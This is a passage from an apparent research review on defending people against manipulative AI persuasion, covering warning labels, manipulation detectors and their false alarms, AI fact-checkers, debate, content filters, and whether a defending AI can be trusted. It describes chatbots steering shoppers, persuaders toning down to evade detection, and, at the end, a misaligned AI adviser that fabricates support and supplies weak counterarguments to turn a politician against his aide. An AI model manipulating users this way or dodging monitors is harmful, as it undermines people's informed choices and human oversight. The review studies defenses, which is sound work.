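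Researchers testing detectors should therefore measure what people do as well as whether they notice manipulation. If Poonsiriwong and colleagues had only asked people whether they noticed anything, they would have concluded that the alert was useless. The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous. A company could show that its tool makes people much better at spotting manipulation, but those people might still do what the manipulator wants.

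### Why labels did little for shoppers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (April 2026), Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro tested a more familiar kind of warning. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books in a real catalog as "sponsored", then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from the catalog. On an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% picked a sponsored book. With a chatbot that also listed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of those shoppers said they had noticed any bias.

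Another group used the same kind of promotional chatbot, but the researchers warned them that it would promote some of the products and labelled each of those "Sponsored". Even so, 55.5% picked a sponsored book, a reduction small enough to be due to chance. Compared with the neutral chatbot, promotion added 34.4 points without labels and 28.7 with them, so the protection rate was about 17%. Given the uncertainty in the reduction, that rate could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 37%. The researchers ran the labelled condition in a separate round about two weeks later, so the comparison is a little weaker than one within a single round.

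People who saw the labels were also surprisingly bad at identifying the books the chatbot promoted. They scored 35.1% on average, compared with 17.9% for people without labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with the way the chatbot was arguing. When the researchers later explained the whole experiment, the share of people who preferred their book to a $1 bonus fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among those who had seen the labels, so they seem to have learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

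The way the chatbot persuaded people may have made the labels less useful. It praised the sponsored books, but it also attached caveats to the others or described them in a flat sentence or two. These last two tactics were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book. A "Sponsored" label may lead shoppers to discount praise for the book that carries it, but it gives them no reason to doubt faint praise for the other four. The political warning addressed these tactics better because it mentioned that a chatbot may present information selectively.

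Other differences between the two settings could matter just as much. In the political experiments, most people already had an opinion, which they could keep if they distrusted the chatbot. Shoppers had to choose a book, and the same chatbot had described all of their options. The researchers had also asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, so a shopper who ignored the chatbot's pitch had little to go on except the covers and the catalog details.

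Shoppers may also have had little reason to resist. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others, and someone who knew that a chatbot was pushing a promising thriller could sensibly take it. The steered hotel in Paris was a worse deal by measures that anyone could check, which made resistance easier to justify.

The two studies also measured different things. If a warning makes someone slightly less convinced, the change will show up on a 100-point scale, but it won't affect which book she picks unless she now prefers another one. This difference may explain part of the gap between 48% and 17%.

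Nobody has yet separated these explanations. A researcher could start by giving shoppers the political warning, or by adding a sentence about how a chatbot can make the alternatives sound worse than they are. Giving some shoppers independent reviews of all five books would also help, since a warning may work only for people who have another source of information.

### False alarms

A general warning appears once, but a detector judges every reply. Because most replies are honest, even a quite accurate detector can be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose a user receives 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 10 are manipulative. A detector that catches 90% of manipulative replies will flag 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 honest replies, it will produce about 50 false alerts. Only about 15% of its alerts (9 of 59) will then be correct.

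AI Watchdog's detector was less accurate than this. Each participant saw 28 replies, 10 of them scripted to be manipulative. In the group that could dismiss the alert, the detector missed an average of 1.3 of those 10 and wrongly flagged 4.1 of the other 18. It agreed with the script on about 80% of replies in the experiment, down from 92% when the researchers chose it from nine candidates. Some of these may not be real errors, because the chatbot didn't always manipulate when the script called for it and occasionally manipulated when it wasn't supposed to.

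About two-thirds of the alerts were still correct, but only because more than a third of the replies were manipulative. The table shows what happens when manipulation is rarer. The strict detector in the last row is hypothetical.

| Detector | Manipulative replies per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 357 (as in AI Watchdog) | 321 | 32 | 91% |
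| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Error rates from AI Watchdog | 10 | 9 | 224 | 4% |
| Strict: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 10 | 6 | 5 | 55% |

The strict detector misses four manipulative replies out of ten, but a user might pay more attention to its alerts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people responded less and less to repeated warnings, although changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. They also cite brain-imaging research in which people were more likely to disregard a warning that interrupted a task than one that came at a quieter moment. If a user dismisses half of the 90% detector's alerts without reading them, it protects her from 4 or 5 manipulative replies out of ten, compared with 6 for the strict detector if she reads all of its alerts.

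No one knows how quickly people tire of manipulation alerts. In AI Watchdog, the people who could dismiss alerts got about 13 in a roughly half-hour session, and the alerts still reduced compliance. A month of alerts that are mostly wrong would be a much harder test.

False alarms can also do damage when people take them seriously. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions with a chatbot's help, such as whom to hire or where to invest. The chatbot had a hidden goal in two of the decisions and was honest in the other two. Half of the participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private advice when it suspected manipulation. The warden reduced the manipulative chatbots' success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, but it also reduced the rate at which honest chatbots helped people reach the right decision by 8.6 percentage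 points.

Some of the warden's mistakes were understandable. It often mistook an honest chatbot's discussion of two job candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. It also treated advice to choose the investment with the best expected return as possible manipulation, which reinforced the fears of people who were already nervous about losses.

Based on these results, if 10 of every 1,000 conversations are manipulative, the warden prevents 3 or 4 bad decisions in those 10 and spoils about 85 good ones in the other 990. If making a bad decision and spoiling a good one are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least about one conversation in five is manipulative.

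A successful manipulation and a spoiled decision usually don't do equal harm, though. At 10 in 1,000, the warden would prevent as much harm as it caused if a successful manipulation were about 24 times as harmful as a spoiled decision. A chatbot trying to empty someone's bank account could easily do that much harm, but one recommending a novel probably couldn't. The estimate is also rough, because the 8.6 points come from a small study and some of the spoiled decisions weren't very bad. For instance, when an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder, people with a warden typically offered to upload particular files instead of refusing to help. The estimate still suggests that people should turn on a detector like this one only for decisions where manipulation is either common or very harmful.

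### Persuaders that know about the defense

The persuaders in the experiments on political warnings, AI Watchdog, book shopping and wardens were existing models following written instructions. None of the papers reports training a persuader against the defense it faced, so the results show how well these defenses work against persuaders that haven't been trained to beat them.

The shopping study comes closest to testing a persuader that adapts. In the labelled condition, the chatbot's instructions mentioned the labels, and the chatbot sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent, it toned down its pitch, giving fewer caveats about the other books and making its descriptions more even in length. This instruction made the promotion even harder for shoppers to spot.

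But the chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its intent. Only 40.7% of people picked a sponsored book when it was being subtle, and its influence relative to the neutral chatbot fell from 34.4 percentage points to 13.9. That is a drop of about 60%, far more than the labels achieved. A detector might therefore protect people without raising an alert, if the persuader has to become milder to get past it. However, the chatbot in this study was hiding from shoppers rather than from a detector, and only because its instructions told it to. A model trained against a particular detector might learn to get past it while losing less of its influence.

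## Fact-checkers and advisors that argue back

Warnings and alerts urge caution, but they give people nothing to weigh against what the chatbot has said. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found that alerts explaining each manipulative tactic cut the shift in people's beliefs by 78%. But they point out that people can learn about the manipulation and still not know what to make of the advice itself. A fact-checker helps by comparing individual claims with evidence. An advisor can go further by supplying what a message leaves out or arguing against it.

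### The four steps of a fact-check

Human fact-checkers can't keep up with chatbots. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a study of AI fact-checking in several languages, estimates that the world's 400 or so fact-checking organizations produce about 110,000 checks a year. The chatbots that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested on British participants made more than four times that many claims in a single study.

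An automated checker picks out a claim, looks for evidence, reaches a verdict and shows it to the user. Picking out the claim can be hard because people can imply things without stating them. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) gives the example of a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes under her plan when she knows that everyone will. The sentence is literally true, so a checker that extracts only the literal claim will rate it true.

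A search for evidence can fail even when the evidence exists. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), which tests how well AI systems detect misleading videos, describes searches that kept returning to the same wrong topic. Other systems found the original video but stopped without working out how someone had altered it.

A checker can also find the right evidence and misread it. In *Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* (2026), one article passed off real footage of an old flood as current. The system found evidence dating the flood to 2019 but judged the article true because the footage did not contradict the claim. It also rejected a claim that was true but not shown in the video. The system gathered evidence on all 51 false articles, so the researchers attribute its mistakes to interpretation rather than search.

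Both errors came from treating a lack of evidence as an answer, and no simple rule would prevent this. A charity that asks for money but appears in no public record may well not exist, but a small hotel can repaint its lobby without any public record mentioning it, so the lack of a record isn't evidence that it didn't.

Many checkers produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff for calling a claim false. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.4 mini on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. At the cutoff the researchers chose, the model correctly classified 92% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones.

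Suppose a persuader makes 22 claims in a conversation and 7 are false, roughly what Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues expect from a highly optimized AI. A checker with these error rates would flag about 6 of the 7 false claims and about 7 of the 15 true ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The real share of wrong flags might be lower, because journalists tend to check claims that already look doubtful, so the true claims in PolitiFact's files are probably harder to judge than most.

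### A misleading message with no false claims

Even a checker that judged every claim correctly would miss some misleading messages. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalog of biased sentences from the news, includes a German newspaper's report of a poll about the public broadcaster ARD, which conservatives often accuse of leaning left. The newspaper reported that only half of respondents considered ARD's programs balanced, while 22% thought they leaned left.

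A claim-by-claim checker would split this into two claims, find in the poll that about half of the respondents did say "balanced" and 22% did say "left", and mark both claims true. But the newspaper left out the 19% who thought ARD leaned conservative. That omission makes the poll seem to confirm that the public sees ARD as left-wing, even though the two groups of critics differ by only three points.

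A careful reader could have noticed that 50% and 22% leave more than a quarter of the respondents unaccounted for. Most omissions are harder to notice. For example, if a chatbot lists five true advantages of rent control, readers can't tell from the list how many disadvantages it left out.

*RCMN* (2026), a dataset of misleading public statements from 2019 to 2025, lists omission or selective presentation as the main problem in 17.6% of cases. Selective presentation may matter more when the persuader is an AI, because an AI makes so many accurate claims that removing the false ones would still leave a long, one-sided list of true ones.

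AI systems can also look for omissions, but this is much harder than checking the claims in a message. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an attempt to find facts missing from AI-written medical notes. A system that checked the notes fact by fact flagged 45 of the 87 notes in which a panel had confirmed an omission, and in about three-quarters of those 45 it named a fact that the panel had also found missing. This was a fairly favorable test because the system had a transcript of the conversation each note was supposed to summarize, whereas there is no comparable record of everything a message about rent control should include.

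Reviewers also have to decide which omissions matter, because honest writers leave things out too, and a tool that flagged every omission would flag almost everything. In the same study, the share of notes in which reviewers found something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on their instructions. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorted omissions in news stories into eight types and found that one type, simplifying complex issues, was more common in real news than in fake news.

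### What AI fact-checks do to people's beliefs

A correct verdict is useful only if it helps people judge what they read. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 2,159 Americans with 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-checks, some saw a check by ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, some could click to see that check, and some saw checks by humans.

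The researchers measured discernment, which is the percentage of true headlines a person believes minus the percentage of false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 35% of the false ones scores 25 points, and someone who believes all or none of the headlines scores zero. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. Discernment was 4.5 points lower when people had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

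ChatGPT had correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It called four of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzes the experiment, counts "unsure" as a mistake and so puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%. Participants who saw the checks were 12.8 percentage points less likely to believe the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, and 9.1 points more likely to believe the false headlines it was unsure about.

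Newer fact-checkers can search the web and are much more accurate. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, question a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 about each one, and then rate their trust again. One version of the chatbot drew on left-leaning news sources and the other on right-leaning ones. The chatbots gave the correct verdict 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the version and the type of headline.

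| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

On true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust by about as much as a correct verdict raised it. A checker that is right about true headlines more often than it is wrong should therefore improve people's judgment of them, on average. The GPT-5.1 chatbots were easily accurate enough, but ChatGPT 3.5 was right about three true headlines and wrong about four, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. People also mostly followed the verdicts of chatbots whose politics they saw as different from their own.

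The newer results may still be too optimistic about protection against an AI persuader. The false headlines came from fact-checking websites, and the researchers told the chatbots to cite such websites where possible, so the answer was often already online. A lie that a chatbot invents for one person in a private conversation won't have a published fact-check. The study also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so it can't show how much ratings would have changed without one.

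A checker that runs in the background of a conversation can mislead people through its silence as well as its verdicts. In earlier experiments cited by He and colleagues, false content seemed more credible because it carried no warning label. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users of automated systems in fields such as aviation act on incorrect advice and overlook problems that the systems fail to flag. The detector in the experiment with the animated dog missed some manipulative replies. If users took the dog's silence as approval, those replies may have been more persuasive than with no detector.

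People may still trust a monitor that makes mistakes. Wachowiak and colleagues found that the warden's users rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, even though it made some good decisions worse.

### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

To decide which omissions matter, an advisor needs a standard for what the user should know. Tarsney proposes one based on what a person would believe and choose in "semi-ideal" conditions. In these conditions, she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and has had enough time to think, given the difficulty of the question. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse in those conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to her choices.

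Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that clearly more Germans consider ARD left-wing than conservative. If she had all the evidence and time to consider it, she would put the chance at 40%. An article that moves her to 45% brings her closer to her informed view. One that moves her to 80% is deceptive, even though it pushes her in the right direction, because she started 10 points from her informed view and ends up 40 points from it.

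Tarsney calls the conditions "semi" ideal because he doesn't assume the person reasons well or draws the right conclusion. He wants a standard that researchers can test by informing real people and seeing what they think. Otherwise, somebody would have to decide what people ought to believe or want, and an AI that steered them toward those beliefs or desires for their own good would count as honest.

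Tarsney defines manipulation only by its effect, while most definitions concern the persuader's methods or intentions. Suppose a chatbot makes a man feel guilty until he sees a doctor, and he would have endorsed going if he had known everything relevant. By Tarsney's definition the chatbot hasn't manipulated him, though many people would say it has. But the definition works well for AI because researchers can apply it without settling whether a chatbot has intentions.

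This definition compares what people do after hearing an AI with what they would endorse if they had plenty of time and the help of a tireless researcher. That standard applies even when the target has no help.

The help an audience actually has also matters, because a statement is manipulative only if it tends to move that audience the wrong way. In the trip-planning experiment, unaided users were much more likely to pick the more expensive, lower-rated hotel than users who got an alert they could dismiss. If most travelers would choose the other hotel after seeing all the prices and ratings, the same sales pitch was much more manipulative for the unaided users than for those who got the alert. Anyone using Tarsney's definition to describe how manipulative an AI is must therefore specify what help its audience had.

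The standard is hard to apply exactly because nobody can read everything relevant to a question such as rent control. Someone has to select and order the material, and a bad selection could also mislead people. Tarsney accepts that researchers would have to approximate the conditions, and estimates that testing even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work.

He therefore proposes "defensive systems", AIs that attach notes to other AIs' statements. A note on the ARD article could say that 19% of respondents thought the broadcaster leaned conservative. Developers could train such a system by having some people research a question at length, then rewarding notes that move other readers toward those people's conclusions. Governments could require the notes, AI companies could agree to carry them, or a charity could offer them through a browser plugin.

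Tarsney also wants AI-generated content to carry a record of the model that wrote it, the prompt it received and its full, unedited output. Publishing the prompt would have immediately exposed the chatbots in most persuasion experiments, because the researchers had told them to persuade. It would do less to expose a model that manipulates people without being told to.

A less demanding alternative, from a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues, is to make AI systems truthful and let users question them. A user could ask the system whether she would change her mind after researching the subject for a day. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough. People often can't question an advertisement or a political message, and a capable AI could discourage them from asking the right questions or give misleading answers that contain no outright falsehood.

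### Hearing both sides

A note gives the user some missing context, but an advisor can also make a full case for the other side. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) gave people competing arguments about urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They found that competition changed the arguments' influence without eliminating it, and that an argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. An advisor that gives a weak reply may therefore do little good, even if it repeats that reply often.

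In AI research, the best-studied form of competition is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge decides which one is right. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge can question it. The judge in a consultancy is much like a target without AI help. Debate adds an opponent as capable as the persuader.

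Early experiments on debate had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which short debates failed to help judges answer questions about a text. Debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read the text and the judge couldn't. In that setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. When the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly.

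Carro and colleagues ran a new test with human judges and no hidden text. Each judge chose between two statements on an unfamiliar subject, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancies, where the AI argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

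Debate helped in this experiment, but 57.6% is only a little above the 50% judges would get by guessing. With roughly 100 people per condition, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The debate group also happened to start below 50%, so its score would probably have risen even if everyone had guessed the second time.

Carro and colleagues found that grouping judges and weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. A newsroom or election office could use this method by having several staff members read the same debate and vote separately.

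AI debate may be most useful to people who already have accurate beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a single AI argued against their beliefs. Judges who read debates were more accurate than those who heard a single AI, and the mainstream group benefited most.

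People who let a weaker AI judge the debate for them may not get the same benefit. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance.

All of these debates were fairer than a real encounter with a manipulative AI is likely to be. The two debaters were equally capable and had the same number of turns, and the 100-word limit kept the dishonest debater from overwhelming the judge with claims. Outside the laboratory, an advisor might be a weaker model that enters the conversation after the persuader has been talking for ten minutes.

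### Conversations that correct false beliefs

An AI can also argue with people who already believe something false. The best-known example is an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). According to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), more than 2,100 people told a chatbot based on GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence they saw for it. The chatbot then argued against the theory for three rounds, tailoring its counterarguments to what each person had said, and people's belief in the theories fell.

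The effect seems to have come from the arguments themselves rather than from people seeing AI as neutral or especially knowledgeable. A later study by Esther Boissin and colleagues, reported in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, presented the same kind of chatbot as either an AI or a human expert, and the label made no difference.

The benefit may last only while the AI is available. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged whether news items were real or fake and then talked to an AI that argued for the correct answer. Those who had been wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations, while those who had been right stayed right in 99%. But the conversations did not lastingly improve people's ability to tell real news from fake.

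These chatbots helped people because the researchers had told them to argue for the truth. Persuasion is symmetric when it works about as well for falsehoods as for truths, and asymmetric when it works much better for truths. A preliminary 2026 study by Costello and others, cited by He and colleagues, found that AI was as effective at increasing belief in conspiracies as at reducing it. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggested symmetry, since Claude's lies swayed people at least as much as its honest arguments did.

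Irving and colleagues conjectured that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage. The evidence for this is weak so far. Carro and colleagues had panels of three AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. When all three were copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone correct judges gave up their answer less often than lone incorrect ones (18.7% versus 25.8%), but with three judges that reversal could be due to chance.

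### Consulting an AI during persuasion

No published experiment appears to have tested what happens when people can consult their own AI while someone else is trying to persuade them. The wardens in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues come close, but they volunteered advice and users couldn't question them. In the study by He and colleagues, participants could question the fact-checkers, but they did so when nobody was trying to persuade them.

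In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan talk with a chatbot that encouraged healthier eating. For some of them, a second chatbot joined as a fellow listener and kept raising doubts. Their attitudes changed by about 0.36 points less on a five-point scale than those of people who talked to the persuader alone. Everyone who met the doubting chatbot had also chatted with it beforehand, so the study can't separate the effect of its doubts from the effect of that friendly chat.

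The advice was good, so the chatbot that doubted it was steering people away from eating better. In other groups, the doubting chatbot gave in halfway through, and people's own acceptance of the advice rose sharply at that moment. If a persuader could win over someone's advisor during a conversation, the advisor might make that person easier to manipulate.

An advisor that waits for questions also depends on people asking them. When DeVerna and colleagues let people choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, about half opened nearly all 40 and the rest opened seven or eight on average. They were not significantly more likely to open the check for a false headline than for a true one. When He and colleagues let people choose between the two chatbots, 89% of liberals picked the one with left-leaning sources and 64% of conservatives the one with right-leaning sources.

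Suppose an advisor removes 60% of a persuader's influence whenever someone consults it, but people consult it in only half of the conversations where they need it. Its protection rate is then 30%. The rate would be lower if people were least likely to consult the advisor when the persuader had already won their trust.

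## Content filters and whether the defending AI can be trusted

An advisor can't help people who don't consult it. A filter avoids this problem by reading every message before the user does, then blocking, summarizing or rewriting it. But the user never sees the original message, so they can't compare it with the filter's version, as they could with an advisor's advice, and they may not know that the filter blocked or changed anything.

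### One message through a filter

Suppose a campaign group sends a tenant this message: "The council is about to betray you! On Thursday it votes on a plan that would let landlords raise rents by up to 20%." The vote is real, but the 20% figure applies only to a few luxury flats. The limit for the tenant's flat is 3%.

| Filter's action | What the tenant sees | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing | The news that there is a vote |
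| Summarize | "Council to vote Thursday on 20% rent rise" | The words "up to", and the sender's anger |
| Rewrite | "On Thursday the council votes on a plan that would let landlords raise rents by up to 20%" | The sender's anger, which was a sign that someone wanted to persuade her |

A milder form of blocking is to move a message so far down the page that few people reach it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this on 1,256 American users of X. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which looked for posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. After a week, users whose feeds had these posts moved down felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, on a 100-degree scale, than users with unaltered feeds. Users whose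 feeds had more such posts added felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both figures have wide margins of error. 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so a filter can probably shift people's feelings in either direction without most of them realizing.

A longer experiment also found a small effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of reordering, replacing or adding posts on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, these narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two American parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on people's knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly fewer positive experiences online. Only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension kept it for a week and completed a survey. Neither experiment included a manipulative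 persuader, so we can't calculate a protection rate from either. The extensions also controlled only part of what people read, and an assistant that controlled all of it might have more influence.

Summaries can change a message's slant. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested how four older models summarize interviews and product reviews. Most changed the framing, for example from neutral to positive, in about 15% of summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5%.

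A slanted summary can change readers' opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. People's attitudes moved toward the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and in several comparisons they moved more among people who trusted AI more. Participants could still read the ordinary search results on the same page, which a filter might have removed.

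Rewriting works best when a message's power comes from its tone. Inoshita (2026), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control*, had a model rewrite 800 news texts in calmer language. A second program scored each text for anger, fear and surprise, and the average score fell by 13%, or 19% when the model also added a sentence of background. Most of the drop was in anger, and fear barely changed. Scores for world news hardly moved, because the rewrites still had to report alarming events such as explosions. The calmer versions were harder to read, and those with added background contradicted the original in 3.6% of cases. The experiment had no human readers, so it can't show whether calmer text leads to calmer decisions.

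Rewriting might even harm the tenant, because she still thinks her rent could rise by 20% and the claim now looks like a neutral notice. A filter that added the 3% limit would help her more than one that removed the word "betray". *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that rewording will do very little against deception, which works through what a message means rather than its style.

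### Barnes's assistant

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the testing organization METR, made an early case for filters in her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*. She doubted that developers would hold back from building persuasive AI, or that lessons in critical thinking would keep up with it. She had more hope that society could learn to recognize manipulative AI systems and ban or label them, and that individuals could filter what they read using AI that distinguishes manipulative content from useful information.

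She argued that developers should build truthful filters, and earn people's trust in them, before AI persuasion becomes too powerful. She thought that once very persuasive AI is common, whoever controls it could take over any effort to make AI truthful. She called this a "point of no return". People who already had a truthful filter by then would be protected.

The same essay describes how a trusted assistant could become the strongest influence on its user. Barnes's "assistant bot" is very good at everyday questions whose answers the user can check. Because it finds the user a good plumber and explains her tax form correctly, she starts to trust it over her friends on questions she can't check. She lets it summarize the news and choose what she sees, and eventually finds it hard to switch to another product. Barnes gave a 30% chance that this would become possible at least a year before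 AI could make long-term strategic plans, though she called her numbers "very made-up".

Barnes also argued that humans evolved among other humans who tried to fool them, so a stranger shouldn't find it easy to change what someone does in a short conversation. But an assistant isn't a stranger, and it may talk to its user every day for years.

It could mislead her without anyone intending it to. In the scenario Barnes considered most typical, companies improve their assistants using customer feedback, and customers give the highest ratings to strong arguments for what they already believe and weak arguments for the other side. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that an agent meant to help people focus might hide information it classes as too distressing or complex, until they no longer encounter unfamiliar views. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic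 AI* (2026), people tell an agent more and rely more on it as they come to trust it, and this can happen too gradually for them to notice.

### Can people avoid manipulation without hiding from each other?

In 2021, Paul Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which people hand over more and more of the economy to AI systems they don't understand. Watchdog AIs warn them of danger, but eventually nobody can tell real warnings from false ones. Christiano assumed that AI in the story would still keep manipulative messages away from most people. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked how people could avoid such messages without shutting themselves in a bubble of trusted humans and AIs.

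Christiano replied that attackers usually can't force anyone to read something. He imagined ignoring most messages from strangers. People who wanted his attention would put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so that a harmful message would cost them something. Automated systems would read each message first and tell him what effect the sender probably intended. He argued that if an attacker can predict that a message will mislead him, an equally capable defender can too.

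Dai then described a harder case, in which an attacker tells his AI to chat with Christiano in the attacker's name for as long as it takes to convert him to some ideology, without setting off any alarms. Every message looks like something a friend might write. Dai suggested that a filter could learn what the friend would normally say and flag anything unusual, but he objected that a friend who had honestly changed his mind would look like a victim of manipulation, and his own AI might advise him to keep quiet about it. Moral progress would then depend on which views the filters classed as normal. People might also be unable to fix a bad filter, because anyone who proposed a change could be part of an attack.

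Christiano preferred to judge the messages by their effects instead of modelling the speaker. Suppose the attacker's AI drafts several natural replies each time and always sends the one that pushes hardest toward the ideology. A capable filter couldn't tell from one such reply, but after a few it would notice that the errors all point the same way. He conceded that the filter may not be able to distinguish a rigged conversation from an honest one in which the evidence favors that conclusion, because it sees only the replies the attacker sent and not the rejected drafts. This can happen when the right answer depends on things that other people know but the user and filter don't.

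Dai argued in a comment on Barnes's essay that developers can easily ask people whether a philosophical argument persuaded them, but that nobody knows how to check whether it should have.

Christiano's answer seems good for messages like the tenant's, where the filter can look up the facts and the sender has something to lose. It is weaker when an apparent friend slowly converts someone, and experiments with a single conversation can't show whether it works in that case. Christiano was mainly thinking about people going about their ordinary business, and he hoped they would put off the hardest moral questions until a safer time. He worried that they would instead keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to interfere. He thought the problem wasn't especially hard in principle but might still be too hard for civilization to handle.

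Groups may want to close themselves off even if individuals don't need to retreat into closed groups. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that ideological groups would use what he calls persuasion tools on outsiders and also on their own members, to keep them loyal. These tools include chatbots, software that coaches human persuaders, and the recommendation systems that choose what people read. The balance between groups might stay the same if they all had equally good tools, but larger groups would have more money and data, which would give them better tools and help them grow further. He expected this to leave fewer, stronger ideologies, with fewer internal splits.

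A group's filter could be one of these tools. It might block both manipulation and fair criticism from outsiders, and members would have trouble telling the two apart. In a test with outside persuaders, such a filter would have an excellent protection rate. Barnes thought that fear of manipulation would make people want this kind of protection, especially for their children.

Kokotajlo expected defenses to improve too, so that public reasoning would get somewhat worse rather than suddenly collapse. One commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that print and radio had become more truthful as more people gained access to them. Kokotajlo doubted that this would carry over, because he thought religion and politics reward truth less than science and business do.

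### A defender with goals of its own

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes one that advises a politician and tries to turn him against a longtime aide. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells him that the aide is secretly undermining him. A think-tank report and many emails from voters seem to support this, but the same AI wrote or promoted much of this material. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, it gives him the weakest counterarguments available. He has no particular reason to doubt the claim about his aide more than the many surprising claims that turned out to be true.

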